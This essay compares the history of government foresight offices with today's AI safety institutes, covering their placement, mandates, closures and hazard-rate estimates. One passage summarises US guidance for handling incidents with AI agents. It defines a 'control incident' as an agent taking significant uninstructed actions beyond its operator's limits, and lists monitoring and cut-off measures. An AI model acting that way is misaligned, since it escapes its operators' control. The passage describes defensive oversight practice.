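# What the rise and fall of government foresight offices suggests for AI safety institutes

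## Foresight offices and government AI institutes

A foresight office is a government unit whose main job is to study possible futures and advise on them. Governments have opened such offices since the 1970s, and have renamed or closed many of them. An AI safety institute, whatever its current name, is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. The first dates from 2023. Foresight offices have a long enough record to suggest how AI safety institutes may fare. The practical question is which choices of placement (where an office sits in government and to whom it reports) and mandate (its tasks and its powers to carry them out) keep an office open, which give it a say in decisions, and whether those two aims conflict.

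### What a foresight office produces

Much of the routine work is horizon scanning. Staff go through research papers, patents, statistics and the press, and talk to specialists, looking for early signs of change that no department has yet taken up. They also write scenarios, which are coherent accounts of how the world might look at a later date, based on a few forces whose direction is uncertain. Officials can then check whether a policy would work in more than one scenario. Long-term reports combine the scanning and the scenarios for ministers and the public.

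*Global Trends* is a well-known example, published roughly every four years since 1997 by the US National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range analysis for the head of the American intelligence services. The 2021 edition, *Global Trends 2040*, covers population, environment, economics and technology, then how societies and states might respond, and ends with five scenarios. In one, the democracies recover under American leadership. In another, the United States and China trade heavily while competing, and in a third, the world splits into self-sufficient blocs. The scenarios are not forecasts, so nobody could have checked them against facts in 2021, and no rule required officials to take them into account.

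### What an AI safety institute produces

The central task of a government AI institute is testing models before release. Developers give government evaluators access to a model, and the evaluators set it tasks in fields such as hacking, biology and chemistry. The US institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a notice of May 2026, describes this testing under agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers frequently provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can also see what a model can do when safeguards don't block it. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. CAISI had by then completed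 more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

Testing after release is simpler when the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because an institute can then run the model without permission. NIST lists an April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with published weights.

The institutes also do research, build software for running tests and write voluntary guidance. In October 2026 CAISI and two US security agencies issued ten practices for handling incidents that occur while a company trains or evaluates AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They include giving an agent only the access it needs, routing its network traffic through a monitored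 gateway, and building a way to cut it off quickly.

The document also defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits its operator set. The AI system is the source of the incident, rather than the target as in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. If an outsider tricked the agent with a planted instruction, the action counts as instructed and falls outside the definition. No company has to follow the list, but a security engineer can check a training run against it right away, which a reader of *Global Trends* can't do with a scenario.

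### The UK and US institutes

| | United Kingdom (AISI) | United States (CAISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023, out of the Foundation Model Taskforce of April 2023 | 2023, under President Biden's executive order on AI |
| Names | AI Safety Institute, to February 2025; AI Security Institute since | US AI Safety Institute, to June 2025; Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to autumn 2026; Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since |
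| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, to July 2026; Cabinet Office since | NIST, in the Department of Commerce, throughout |
| Present position | December 2026: active, with two directors | November 2026: active, with an acting director and an informal reporting line to the White House |

The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies, is useful on the founding but puts the British renaming in January 2025, though ministers announced it in Munich in February 2025. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, dates the first American renaming to 3 June 2025. The second followed President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records. The last entry in the American column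 rests on an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), which cites two unnamed former officials for its claim about whom the staff report to.

The British institute's parent body is also easy to get wrong. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*, a July 2026 fact sheet, says that responsibility for AISI moves to the Cabinet Office. Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026) places it in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The accounts are nearly compatible, because the new office houses the core Cabinet Office functions. When AISI's directors posted *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on its website at the end of November, the foot of the page still named the department that the prime minister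 had abolished in July.

### What the institutes cannot do

Neither AISI nor CAISI can block a model's release or compel a company to submit a model for testing. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, notes that AISI lacks direct regulatory powers and that no AI company or federal agency is legally required to listen to CAISI.

This still appears to hold in early December 2026. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November that AI could outrun human control. According to 10 Downing Street's account of the appearance, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. His office mentioned one bill, on cyber defences at essential services, data centres and IT providers, and announced no new powers for AISI.

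In the United States, CAISI's list of tasks, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page as of 24 November, refers to voluntary agreements and standards. The accord that President Trump signed with AI companies in September relies on the companies' own controls and on outside auditors. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report of 4 December, reports that the companies have promised to set up internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

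Other parts of a government may have the power that its institute lacks. In 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but according to Transformer, the institute played only a peripheral part in the decisions.

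### Other national institutes and the EU AI Office

The OECD entry names Japan, Canada, France, South Korea, Singapore and the United States as countries that set up institutes on the British model. They cooperate through a network founded as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which NIST now lists as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The institutes test, research and advise, but none is a regulator. South Korea's is a partial exception in form, because the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for a safety institute. But the act leaves enforcement to the science ministry.

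The EU AI Office is different in kind because it is part of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act of 2024 against the makers of general-purpose models. Through the office, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

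### Law, money and reorganisation

An office has a statutory footing when an act of the legislature provides for its existence and duties, so that legally ending either requires another act. Statutory footing is separate from regulatory power, as the South Korean case illustrates. No act of Parliament created AISI. Transformer reported in July 2026 that CAISI's duties were not in statute either, but that a House of Representatives committee had just worked on a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would put them there.

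The US Congress permits programmes and funds them in separate laws. An authorisation permits a programme and often names a sum that Congress may spend on it. An appropriation provides the money. One draft bill would authorise $100 million for CAISI, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money, and it had appropriated $10 million for the year. Congress can also fund a programme without an authorisation, and CAISI receives an appropriation every year although no law describes its job.

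A machinery-of-government change creates, merges or abolishes British government departments, or moves functions between them. A prime minister can usually make one without a new act of Parliament. On taking office in July 2026, Burnham abolished the three-year-old science and technology department and divided its work among the business ministry, the culture ministry and the Cabinet Office. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Government, a think tank, that a new department costs at least £15 million at the outset and far more in lost productivity. It also reports a warning by AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, that civil servants leave when reorganisations seem random.

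### Durability and influence

Hogarth's warning bears on what it means for such an office to survive. An office is durable if its function, staff and budget continue, whether or not its name does. By that standard, a reorganisation that drives away the people who know how to run the tests does damage even if the organisation chart stays the same.

Influence is a change in a government's or company's decision that would not have happened without the office's work. It is much harder to observe, because it depends on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. When Burnham appeared before MPs, for example, he quoted AISI's letter and called for an international agreement. Outsiders can only guess how much the letter contributed to that call, because he had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, and a cyberattack had just forced services at the Department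 for Work and Pensions offline.

An office can survive with very little influence. Transformer's article describes CAISI as sidelined, meaning that the office still exists but others make the decisions in its field. The article acknowledges that nobody was threatening to close the centre. It relies partly on unnamed sources, so its account of who mattered in the White House is less reliable than its account of the budget.

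### Grounds for the comparison

Both kinds of office are small groups of specialists inside much larger organisations, and a minister can close or remake one without disturbing any service the public uses. Both also deal with harms that are distant or uncertain. In warning Burnham that AI capabilities could outrun human oversight, AISI's directors wrote that they "remain highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A minister who spends money in response to such a warning may never learn whether the spending was needed. Neither kind of office has an obvious group of voters to defend it, as pensioners will defend a pensions agency, because the people who gain from avoiding a catastrophe in fifteen years' time do not know who they are.

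That last point is weaker for AI than it was even a year ago. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined consumer and safety organisations in asking the Senate for binding standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026), though their letter does not mention CAISI. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. Few foresight offices can have had supporters of that size, but support from a company whose products CAISI tests has drawbacks as well as benefits.

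The comparison could also fail because AI institutes produce technical work that others can use or check, such as test results, measurements, software tools and standards, while foresight offices produced advice about the future. Technical work may win an institute support from people who would never have read a foresight scenario. It may equally make enemies, since a bad test result reflects on a particular company.

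AI institutes also depend more on companies than foresight offices do. A foresight team can do most of its work from published material and conversation. An institute that wants to test a model before release needs the developer to provide it. The institute also recruits from the same small pool of specialists as developers do; CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI. A developer that loses patience with an institute can withhold its next model or hire the institute's evaluators.

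AI also changes faster than the subjects foresight offices usually studied. *Global Trends* looked two decades ahead, and each edition could take four years. An office working on that timescale can wait out a hostile minister and resume later with its material mostly intact. CAISI finished its 40-odd evaluations in about two and a half years, and many of the models it tested already have successors. If an institute loses access or staff for six months, its tests may no longer measure anything of interest when it resumes.

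## The record of foresight offices, from creation to closure

Of the fifteen foresight bodies in the table below, ten have closed, merged or lapsed, and five still operate. One of the five, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, closed in 2025 and then reopened with a smaller budget. The last column shows whether a new government took office in the two years before a body ended, because people often attribute closures to new governments discarding their predecessors' projects. For the American congressional office, the column shows whether Congress had a new majority.

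| Body | Created | Placement | Legal basis | Ending | New government in the two years before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Policy Review Staff, UK | 1971 | Cabinet Office | Prime minister's decision | 1983: prime minister closed it | No |
| Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), Netherlands | 1972, provisionally | Independent council attached to the prime minister's ministry | Act of 1976 | Active | – |
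| Office of Technology Assessment, US | 1972 | Congress | Act of 1972 | 1995: Congress ended its funding and left the act in place | Yes, January 1995 |
| Secretariat for Futures Studies, Sweden | 1973 | Prime minister's office at first | Government decision | 1987: became an independent research institute | No |
| Office of Net Assessment, US | 1973 | Department of Defense | Departmental directive | Active: closed and restored in 2025 | Yes, January 2025 |
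| Commission for the Future, New Zealand | 1977 | Independent commission reporting to a minister | Act of 1977 | 1982: government abolished it | No |
| Planning Council, New Zealand | 1977 | Independent council advising the government | Act of 1977 | 1991: government abolished it | Yes, 1990 |
| Commission for the Future, Australia | 1985 | Federal agency, begun under the science minister | Government decision | 1998: closed after years of shrinking budgets | Unclear |
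| Committee for the Future, Finland | 1993 | Parliament | Parliament's own rules, permanent since 2000 | Active | – |
| Commission for Future Generations, Israel | 2001 | Parliament | Act of 2001 | 2006: parliament appointed no new commissioner | Unclear |
| Prime Minister's Strategy Unit, UK | 2002 | Cabinet Office | Prime minister's decision | 2010: new government wound it up | Yes, May 2010 |
| Commissioner for Future Generations, Hungary | 2008 | Parliament | Act of 2007 | End of 2011: merged into the general ombudsman's office | Yes, May 2010 |
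| Centre for Strategic Futures, Singapore | 2009 | Prime minister's office | Government decision | Active | – |
| "Minister for the future", Sweden | 2014 | Cabinet | Prime minister's appointment | 2016: post disappeared in a reshuffle | Unclear |
| Future Generations Commissioner, Wales | 2016 | Independent commissioner | Act of 2015 | Active | – |

Several of these dates depend on what counts as a beginning. Alafaci's encyclopedia entry, *Commission for the Future*, dates the Australian commission to 1 January 1985. According to *The Commission for the Future or the National Innovation Council* (2013), the government set it up towards the end of 1984, and it became fully operational only in early 1986. Future Times Aotearoa's blog post *How New Zealand Led The World in Futuring* (2021) dates it to about the same time as New Zealand's commission, which is nearly a decade too early.

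Three entries in the last column are unclear. Australia changed government in March 1996, so a closure in February 1998 would fall within the two years, but one in June would not. In Israel, the commissioner's term ran out in an election year. The Swedish post ended 19 months after a change of government, but the incoming government had created it.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised the US Congress on the effects of new technology. Its closure is the best documented, and its subject was closer to an AI safety institute's than those of most other closed offices. It grew out of a complaint by members of both parties in the 1960s that federal agencies proposed expensive technical programmes to Congress and also supplied the experts who testified in favour of them. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, by the Congressional Research Service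 (CRS), quotes a member telling the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' expertise.

The Technology Assessment Act of October 1972 required OTA to give Congress early indications of the probable good and bad effects of technology. Executive agencies had to supply information on request. But the act prohibited OTA from operating laboratories or test facilities, so its staff mostly judged evidence that others had produced. *Science and Congress*, The New Atlantis' history of the office, gives the example of a 1983 study of lie detectors, in which the staff reviewed existing research and found no scientific basis for using polygraphs to screen personnel. Congress relied partly on that study when it strictly limited employers' use of the test in 1988.

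A board of six senators and six representatives governed OTA. Each party held three seats from each chamber, regardless of which party had the majority, and the chair alternated between the House and Senate. The board hired the director for up to six years and could dismiss him early. Most studies began with a request from a committee chair. According to The New Atlantis, OTA then wanted the agreement of the committee's senior minority member, and the board had to approve the project. The final report set out several policy options without recommending any.

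In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber attributes this caution to the structure of Congress. He argues that experts behave differently depending on the institution they serve. An adviser to a president serves one person and can gain by being loyal. OTA answered to both parties and to competing committees, several of which could hurt it, so its safest course was to be useful to all of them and take no side.

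The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) opened in 1974, and in its first years some board members placed their own aides on its staff. In May 1977 its first director, Emilio Daddario, resigned abruptly amid reports that Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's Democratic chairman, wanted to install an ally. Daddario denied that anyone had forced him out. A Republican soon quit the board, complaining that Kennedy ran it alone. The next director, the former Republican governor Russell Peterson, ended the patronage even though a senator threatened to halve his budget. He then fell out with Senator Orrin Hatch, a Republican, over a proposed study of population growth, and resigned in early 1979. OTA's reputation improved under his successor, John Gibbons, who stayed until 1993.

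### Budget, staff and usefulness

OTA's appropriation rose from $2 million in the 1974 fiscal year to $21.3 million in 1995, or from $8.6 million to $33.4 million at 2019 prices, though it peaked in real terms in 1992. Congress capped OTA's staff at 130 in 1978 and raised the cap in stages to 143. Some counts are much higher. *On the Edge* (1995), an American Institute of Physics bulletin, gives 190 employees for 1995, but CRS suspects that figures from 1992 onwards include contractors. OTA also consulted perhaps 2,000 outside experts a year. OTA cost about 1 per cent of what Congress spent on itself.

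That money bought Congress around 750 assessments, background papers and other documents over OTA's lifetime. Critics complained that major reports usually took 18 to 24 months and that some arrived after Congress had made the decision. OTA's defenders replied that many of its subjects came up in Congress repeatedly, so a report that missed one bill could still inform the next. That is fair for a subject like dementia care, but it doesn't help a committee that has to vote before the report is finished.

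The other complaint was duplication. Congress already had CRS, the General Accounting Office (GAO) and the Congressional Budget Office, and could ask the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Democrats raised this objection too. In 1979 the Democratic senator Jim Sasser, who chaired OTA's funding subcommittee, said colleagues kept telling him that OTA repeated the work of other agencies and that its studies went unused. Much of the overlap was only in subject matter. CRS answered questions quickly, GAO mainly audited existing programmes, and the Academies looked for a consensus, whereas OTA compared options over a year or more.

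### The missile-defence reports

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles. OTA published a background paper on it in April 1984. A physicist under contract wrote the paper alone, without OTA's usual advisory panel. He concluded that the chance of the defence working as advertised was "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation". The Pentagon and the White House objected strenuously.

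The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a critique the same year that was more mixed than its reputation suggests. According to CRS, it praised OTA's independence and said its quality controls were as careful as those of comparable agencies. But it accused at least one OTA division of putting the goal of discrediting missile defence ahead of balanced analysis, and claimed the paper disclosed highly sensitive information. Gibbons asked three analysts to review the paper, and they advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage described all three as unsympathetic to missile defence.

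OTA's second report, in 1985, followed the usual procedure and was more equivocal than the first. The third, in 1988, ran to about 900 pages in its classified version and concluded that the missile-defence system could at best destroy a modest fraction of incoming missiles. Democrats used it to argue for cutting the programme. Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican, said that OTA had lost its pretence of objectivity. Rush Holt, a Democrat who later served in the House, thought the staff had simply reported that the technology would not work.

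The New Atlantis treats Republican resentment over these reports as one cause of the closure, though it concedes that Republicans rarely admitted this in public. The evidence is circumstantial. The last report came out seven years before OTA closed, and Curt Weldon, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on military research, defended OTA in 1995. I think the dispute most likely left OTA with few allies in the party that later looked for something to cut, but this does not explain why the cut came in 1995.

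### The votes of 1995

A few conservatives tried to end OTA's funding in 1993 but failed. In November 1994 the Republicans won both chambers of Congress for the first time in four decades, having promised to cut Congress's own spending. By March 1995 Senator Connie Mack, the new chairman of the Senate subcommittee that funded OTA, had announced that he would end its funding. The House left its seats on OTA's board unfilled that year, so the senators on the board continued without House members.

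The House committee's spending bill included no money for OTA. On 21 June Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed keeping the office open within the Library of Congress on a reduced budget of $15 million. According to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), the House accepted his wording by 228 votes to 201, then rejected the amendment itself by 214 to 213. Democrats accused the Republican leaders of ending the vote while two members were still trying to cast theirs. After an uproar, the leaders agreed to cancel the result.

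The House voted again the next day. Ron Packard, who managed the bill, told members that the Speaker strongly opposed the amendment and that the Library would lose the money to catalogue a quarter of its new holdings. The roll call in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) shows that the amendment passed anyway, 220 to 204, so CRS is wrong to write that the transfer did not pass. Republicans held the majority, so some of them must have voted for it.

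The Senate was less sympathetic. Its appropriations committee argued that OTA and CRS worked so differently that a merger would damage CRS. On 20 July senators voted 54 to 45 to set aside an amendment from Ernest Hollings, a Democrat, that would have saved OTA, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). In its closing report, OTA gratefully named Hatch, whose quarrel with Peterson had led to a director's departure, among the senators who had worked to save it. A week after the vote, negotiators from the two chambers agreed to close OTA.

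By September the decision to close OTA was part of a $2.2 billion bill that also cut GAO and the staff of congressional committees. The Senate approved the bill by 94 to 4, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate OKs $2.2-Billion Spending Plan for Congress* (1995). The vote is weak evidence of how senators regarded OTA, because a member who wanted to save it would have had to vote against the whole package. OTA closed on 29 September, at the end of the fiscal year.

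The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had only a few committed defenders in each party, won through its bipartisan board. It dealt mainly with committee chairs, and the large group of newly elected members hardly knew it existed. Closing it saved about $22 million a year and showed that Congress was willing to give up an entire agency of its own.

### A law without an office

Congress provided $3.6 million for an orderly shutdown of OTA but did not repeal the 1972 act. American law still provides for the board, a director with a six-year term and the right to demand information, but no one holds these posts or can use that right. Reviving OTA would require an appropriation and new appointments, but no new authorising law. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive the office, but Congress left the money out of the final spending act.

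GAO later took up part of OTA's work. Congress told it to pilot a technology assessment in the 2002 fiscal year, with up to $500,000, and GAO chose to study biometric technology for border control. It produced 16 assessments by 2019, then opened a science and technology office with 49 analysts and plans for 140. CRS notes that Congress never gave GAO statutory authority for these assessments and relied instead on instructions in the reports that accompany spending bills. OTA still had its own law, but it had no money, and GAO was publishing the assessments.

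### New Zealand and Australia

In 1977, New Zealand founded the Planning Council and the Commission for the Future under one act. The Council advised the government on planning and priorities. The Commission looked as far as thirty years ahead, with particular attention to science and technology. It also had to report to a minister, inform members of Parliament and encourage public discussion, according to the University of Auckland's *Commissioner for the future* (2021).

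A group of reforming ministers in Robert Muldoon's National Party government supported the commission, but they did not protect it for long. 1981 was an election year, and parties were reviewing planning agencies. That April, the journalist Oliver Riddell wrote in *Shortcomings in planning N.Z.'s future* that the commission was the most obvious one to scrap. National won the election, and Muldoon's government abolished the commission in 1982. A timeline by the McGuinness Institute (2019), a New Zealand think tank, shows that National was in power both when the commission was created and when it was abolished.

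Its statutory footing slowed the process but did not keep its directors in place. *Commission will continue to function* (The Press, April 1982) reported that only an act of Parliament could abolish the commission, but that both directors would leave on 12 May.

The Planning Council is a useful comparison because it had the same legal basis and faced the same prime minister. Muldoon called some of its recommendations "unhelpful" in 1982, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *Our history*, yet the council lasted until 1991. Advice on current priorities may have been easier to defend than discussion of the 2010s. One pair of offices isn't enough to establish that, and these two also differed in leadership and contacts.

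Barry Jones, science minister in Bob Hawke's Labor government, set up Australia's Commission for the Future. It concentrated on public education, through conferences, workshops, broadcasting and print. With CSIRO, the national science agency, it ran a Greenhouse Project on climate change from 1987 to 1989, according to the history site All Our Yesterdays. Jones left the ministry in 1990, and the commission was much smaller by the time it closed in 1998. His departure can explain only part of this decline, because Alafaci describes wide criticism throughout the commission's life and ever smaller budgets.

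### Sweden and Finland

Sweden's Social Democratic government set up the Secretariat for Futures Studies in 1973, after a working group under the minister Alva Myrdal recommended public research on the future. The secretariat began in the prime minister's office, later moved into the state's research administration, and in 1987 became the independent Institute for Futures Studies, which still exists. Although the research survived, Sweden lost a futures unit close to the prime minister, and a count of closures that followed only the institute would leave out that loss.

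A later Social Democratic prime minister, Stefan Löfven, tried again in October 2014 by appointing Kristina Persson minister for strategic development. The press called her the minister for the future. She had a place in cabinet but no large department, and had to persuade colleagues who controlled the budgets and the legislation. Löfven dropped her in a reshuffle in May 2016 and gave nobody else the title. The post had lasted less than two years, compared with fourteen for the secretariat across its various homes.

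Finland's Committee for the Future has lasted longer than both. Parliament created it as a temporary committee in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are members of parliament from across the parties. The government submits a report on the future once each electoral term, and the committee replies on parliament's behalf. It also studies new technology on its own initiative.

This arrangement avoids some of the weaknesses that made OTA vulnerable. Every large party has members on the committee, its work continues when elections change its membership, and the government's report gives it a regular task. It also costs little, because most of the people who do its work already hold seats in parliament. But it rarely handles legislation, so a government can let it continue without conceding anything, and its long life is therefore only weak evidence of influence.

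### How foresight offices end

An office that depends on one politician becomes vulnerable when that person leaves or loses interest. The Australian commission fits this pattern in part, and the Swedish ministerial post fits it closely, since the prime minister who created the post also ended it. Patrons are useful at the start because they can create an office quickly and make other officials cooperate with it, but the office is in trouble later if nobody else has a reason to keep it.

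New governments looking for savings have closed others. OTA is the clearest example, and in Britain a new coalition committed to spending cuts closed the Strategy Unit in 2010. Closing a small office usually saves a trivial share of the national budget, but it is quick and visible. Independent advisory bodies outside foresight face the same risk. New Zealand's Productivity Commission closed after the change of government in late 2023. *How Can We Make Independent Public Policy Institutions a Less Fragile Species?* (Rosenberg, 2025), by one of its former commissioners, discusses the general problem.

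A foresight office's work can survive a merger or be lost in it. Sweden's secretariat kept working on the same subject after it left central government. Hungary's commissioner became a deputy within a larger ombudsman's office, with less independence. The European Commission, Canada and France have kept foresight teams through several reorganisations and changes of name. OTA's supporters also wanted a merger, but opposition from defenders of the Library of Congress and CRS shows that such a rescue needs a host willing to pay for it.

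Some offices fade without a formal decision to close them. Israel's parliament did not replace its first commissioner when the term ended. The Australian commission shrank for years before it shut, and New Zealand's was losing its directors while its act was still in force. Neglect is easy to miss from outside because the name and website can remain after the budget and specialists have gone.

These causes often overlap. A patron's departure can lead to neglect, which leaves an office with little to show when a new government looks for savings. New Zealand's commission and Britain's Central Policy Review Staff don't fit any of these causes neatly, since sitting governments closed both after winning re-election.

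### Why the cases support only limited conclusions

Of the ten bodies that ended, four did so within two years of a change of government, three did not, and three are unclear (Australia, Israel and the Swedish minister). If a country changes government every seven years on average, the two years after each change cover two-sevenths of the time, so about three of ten endings would fall there by chance. Four or more would do so roughly one time in three. If all three unclear cases also counted, making seven, a result that high would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. The apparent effect of a new government therefore depends almost entirely on how one classifies the unclear cases.

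The cases in the table are also not a representative sample. OTA has a scholarly book, a congressional history and an archive, while a four-person futures team that a ministry disbanded after eighteen months may have left no public trace. Famous closures take up too much of the table, which makes foresight offices look more fragile than they are. Leaving out short-lived teams has the opposite effect. Nobody has a full list of the offices that governments created, so the share that survived is unknown.

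Governments did not decide at random where to place their foresight offices. A prime minister who cares about the long term is more likely to put a foresight unit in his own office, and the unit may then do well because of his interest and end when he leaves. Comparing that unit with a parliamentary committee would mix up the effect of the location with the effect of the patron. Finland's parliament chose to create its foresight committee and later to make it permanent. A legislature willing to do both might also have kept a different kind of foresight body alive, and copying the committee would not make a more divided parliament equally willing to support it.

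## How to measure whether a government office survives

OTA stopped work in September 1995, but its founding act is still in force. CAISI has had three names in three years but has never stopped work. Whether either has ended depends on the definition, and researchers who count the endings of government offices have used definitions that differ enough to change their results.

Five events can look like the end of an office. Legal abolition cancels the law or order that set it up. In a merger, another body absorbs its staff and tasks. Renaming changes its title, whether or not its work changes. An office can also lose the money or people it needs to function. A sidelined office stays open, but others make the decisions in its field.

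| Event | OTA | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal abolition | No: the 1972 act remains | No: no act describes its duties, so closing it would require no repeal |
| Merger | No: the House voted to move it into the Library of Congress, but the Senate refused | No: it has stayed in NIST |
| Renaming | No | Yes: June 2025 and autumn 2026 |
| Loss of budget or staff | Yes: Congress ended its funding in 1995 | No: it has an appropriation, though only an acting director |
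| Sidelining | Partly: a senator said in 1979 that its studies went unused, but committees kept requesting them | Disputed: Transformer reported it in July 2026, but staff have since begun reporting informally to the White House |

Abolition, merger and renaming are easy to count because they usually leave a dated document. But a measure based only on names would show that CAISI has already ended twice and that OTA never ended, even though OTA is the office that closed. Budgets and staff shrink gradually, so counting those losses requires a threshold, such as half the staff within a year. Sidelining is even harder to measure, because an observer needs a list of the decisions in the field and some evidence of who shaped each one.

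### Hazard rates and survival curves

The hazard rate is the chance that an office still alive at the start of a year ends during that year. If T is the age at which an office ends, the hazard in its year t is

h(t) = Pr(T falls in year t, given that the office was alive when year t began)

The survival curve, S(t), gives the share of offices that last beyond year t. An office gets that far only by surviving every year up to then, so

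S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

If the hazard h is the same every year, the share of offices expected to survive t years is (1 − h)^t. At a hazard of 4 per cent a year, 66 per cent of offices remain after ten years and 44 per cent after twenty.

Offices that are still open complicate the estimate. The Welsh commissioner's post, for example, has lasted ten years so far, and nobody knows how much longer it will last. Leaving out such offices would exaggerate the risk of closure, and treating them as permanent would understate it. The standard solution is to count every year in which an office could have closed, whether or not it did, so the Welsh post adds ten years to the total and no closures.

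### An estimate from fifteen foresight bodies

The ten foresight bodies in the earlier table that ended had lasted 99 years between them, subtracting the year of creation from the year of ending. The five still open had lasted 167 years by 2026. The estimated hazard is therefore

h = endings ÷ office-years at risk = 10 ÷ 266 = 0.038

or 3.8 per cent a year. The implied chance of lasting ten years is (1 − 0.038)^10, about 68 per cent. A direct count agrees, since ten of the fifteen reached that age. The constant rate fits less well later on. It leaves 46 per cent of bodies after twenty years, while a survival curve built year by year from the same cases stands at 37 per cent, because four bodies ended at ages twelve to fourteen.

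Ten endings are too few for a precise estimate. If endings occur at random at a steady rate, ten observed endings are compatible with an expected total between 4.8 and 18.4, at the 95 per cent level. Dividing those limits by the 266 office-years gives a hazard between 1.8 and 6.9 per cent a year. The fifteen cases are therefore compatible with a chance of lasting ten years anywhere between 49 and 83 per cent. This interval accounts only for chance, and not for famous closures being better recorded than obscure ones.

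The estimate also depends on what counts as an ending. Sweden's secretariat became a research institute, and Hungary's commissioner joined the ombudsman's office. If both count as survivors up to 2026, there are 8 endings in 320 office-years, the hazard falls to 2.5 per cent, and the chance of lasting ten years rises to 78 per cent. If the only change is to count the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment as having ended in 2025, despite its reopening, the original count rises to 11 endings and the hazard to 4.1 per cent.

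### Why Kaufman and Lewis disagree

Political scientists have studied much larger groups of agencies. *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman, 1976) compared the American federal organisations of 1923 with those of 1973 and found that few had died. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) followed federal agencies created from 1946 onwards and found that most had ended by 1997. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) used the same data, excluding temporary agencies, to study how an agency's risk of termination changes with age. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) followed the organisations founded in President Franklin Roosevelt's first term.

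| Study | Bodies | Followed until | Endings | Endings per 100 agency-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 421 | 1973 | 27 | about 0.3 |
| Lewis | 426 | 1997 | 251 | 3.8 |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 | 1997 | 227 | 3.6 |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 | 2007 | 47 | 2.5 |

The rates in the last column are simple divisions, except Kaufman's, which spreads a 15 per cent loss over fifty years. Lewis reports that 62 per cent of agencies ended, but 251 out of 426 is 59 per cent, which is the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his article.

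Lewis's annual rate is about twelve times Kaufman's, and much of the gap comes from how Kaufman chose his sample. According to Boin and colleagues, 15 per cent of the organisations that existed in 1923 no longer existed by 1973. If that 15 per cent is 27 organisations, about 180 existed in 1923. Kaufman seems to have included the other 240 or so because they existed in 1973, so none of them could count as dead.

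An organisation that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973 would not appear. The New Deal gives an idea of how many that could be. Of its 63 bodies, 43 had closed by 1973, including the National Resources Planning Board, which lasted from 1933 to 1943.

Kaufman also looked only at organisations inside executive departments, many of which carried out core functions of the state. These organisations had already survived their early years when his study period began. Lewis tracked agencies from their creation and included those outside the departments.

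The two men also defined death differently. For Kaufman, an organisation died only when the boundary around its group of people disappeared. Lewis counted an agency as dead if the government eliminated it with all its functions, or if its name, location and function all changed. A change of name alone did not count, nor did the transfer of a whole agency to a new parent. Lewis acknowledged that a dead agency's functions usually go to another agency. For example, when the National Biological Service lost its independence in the mid-1990s, most of its staff and work moved to the US Geological Survey.

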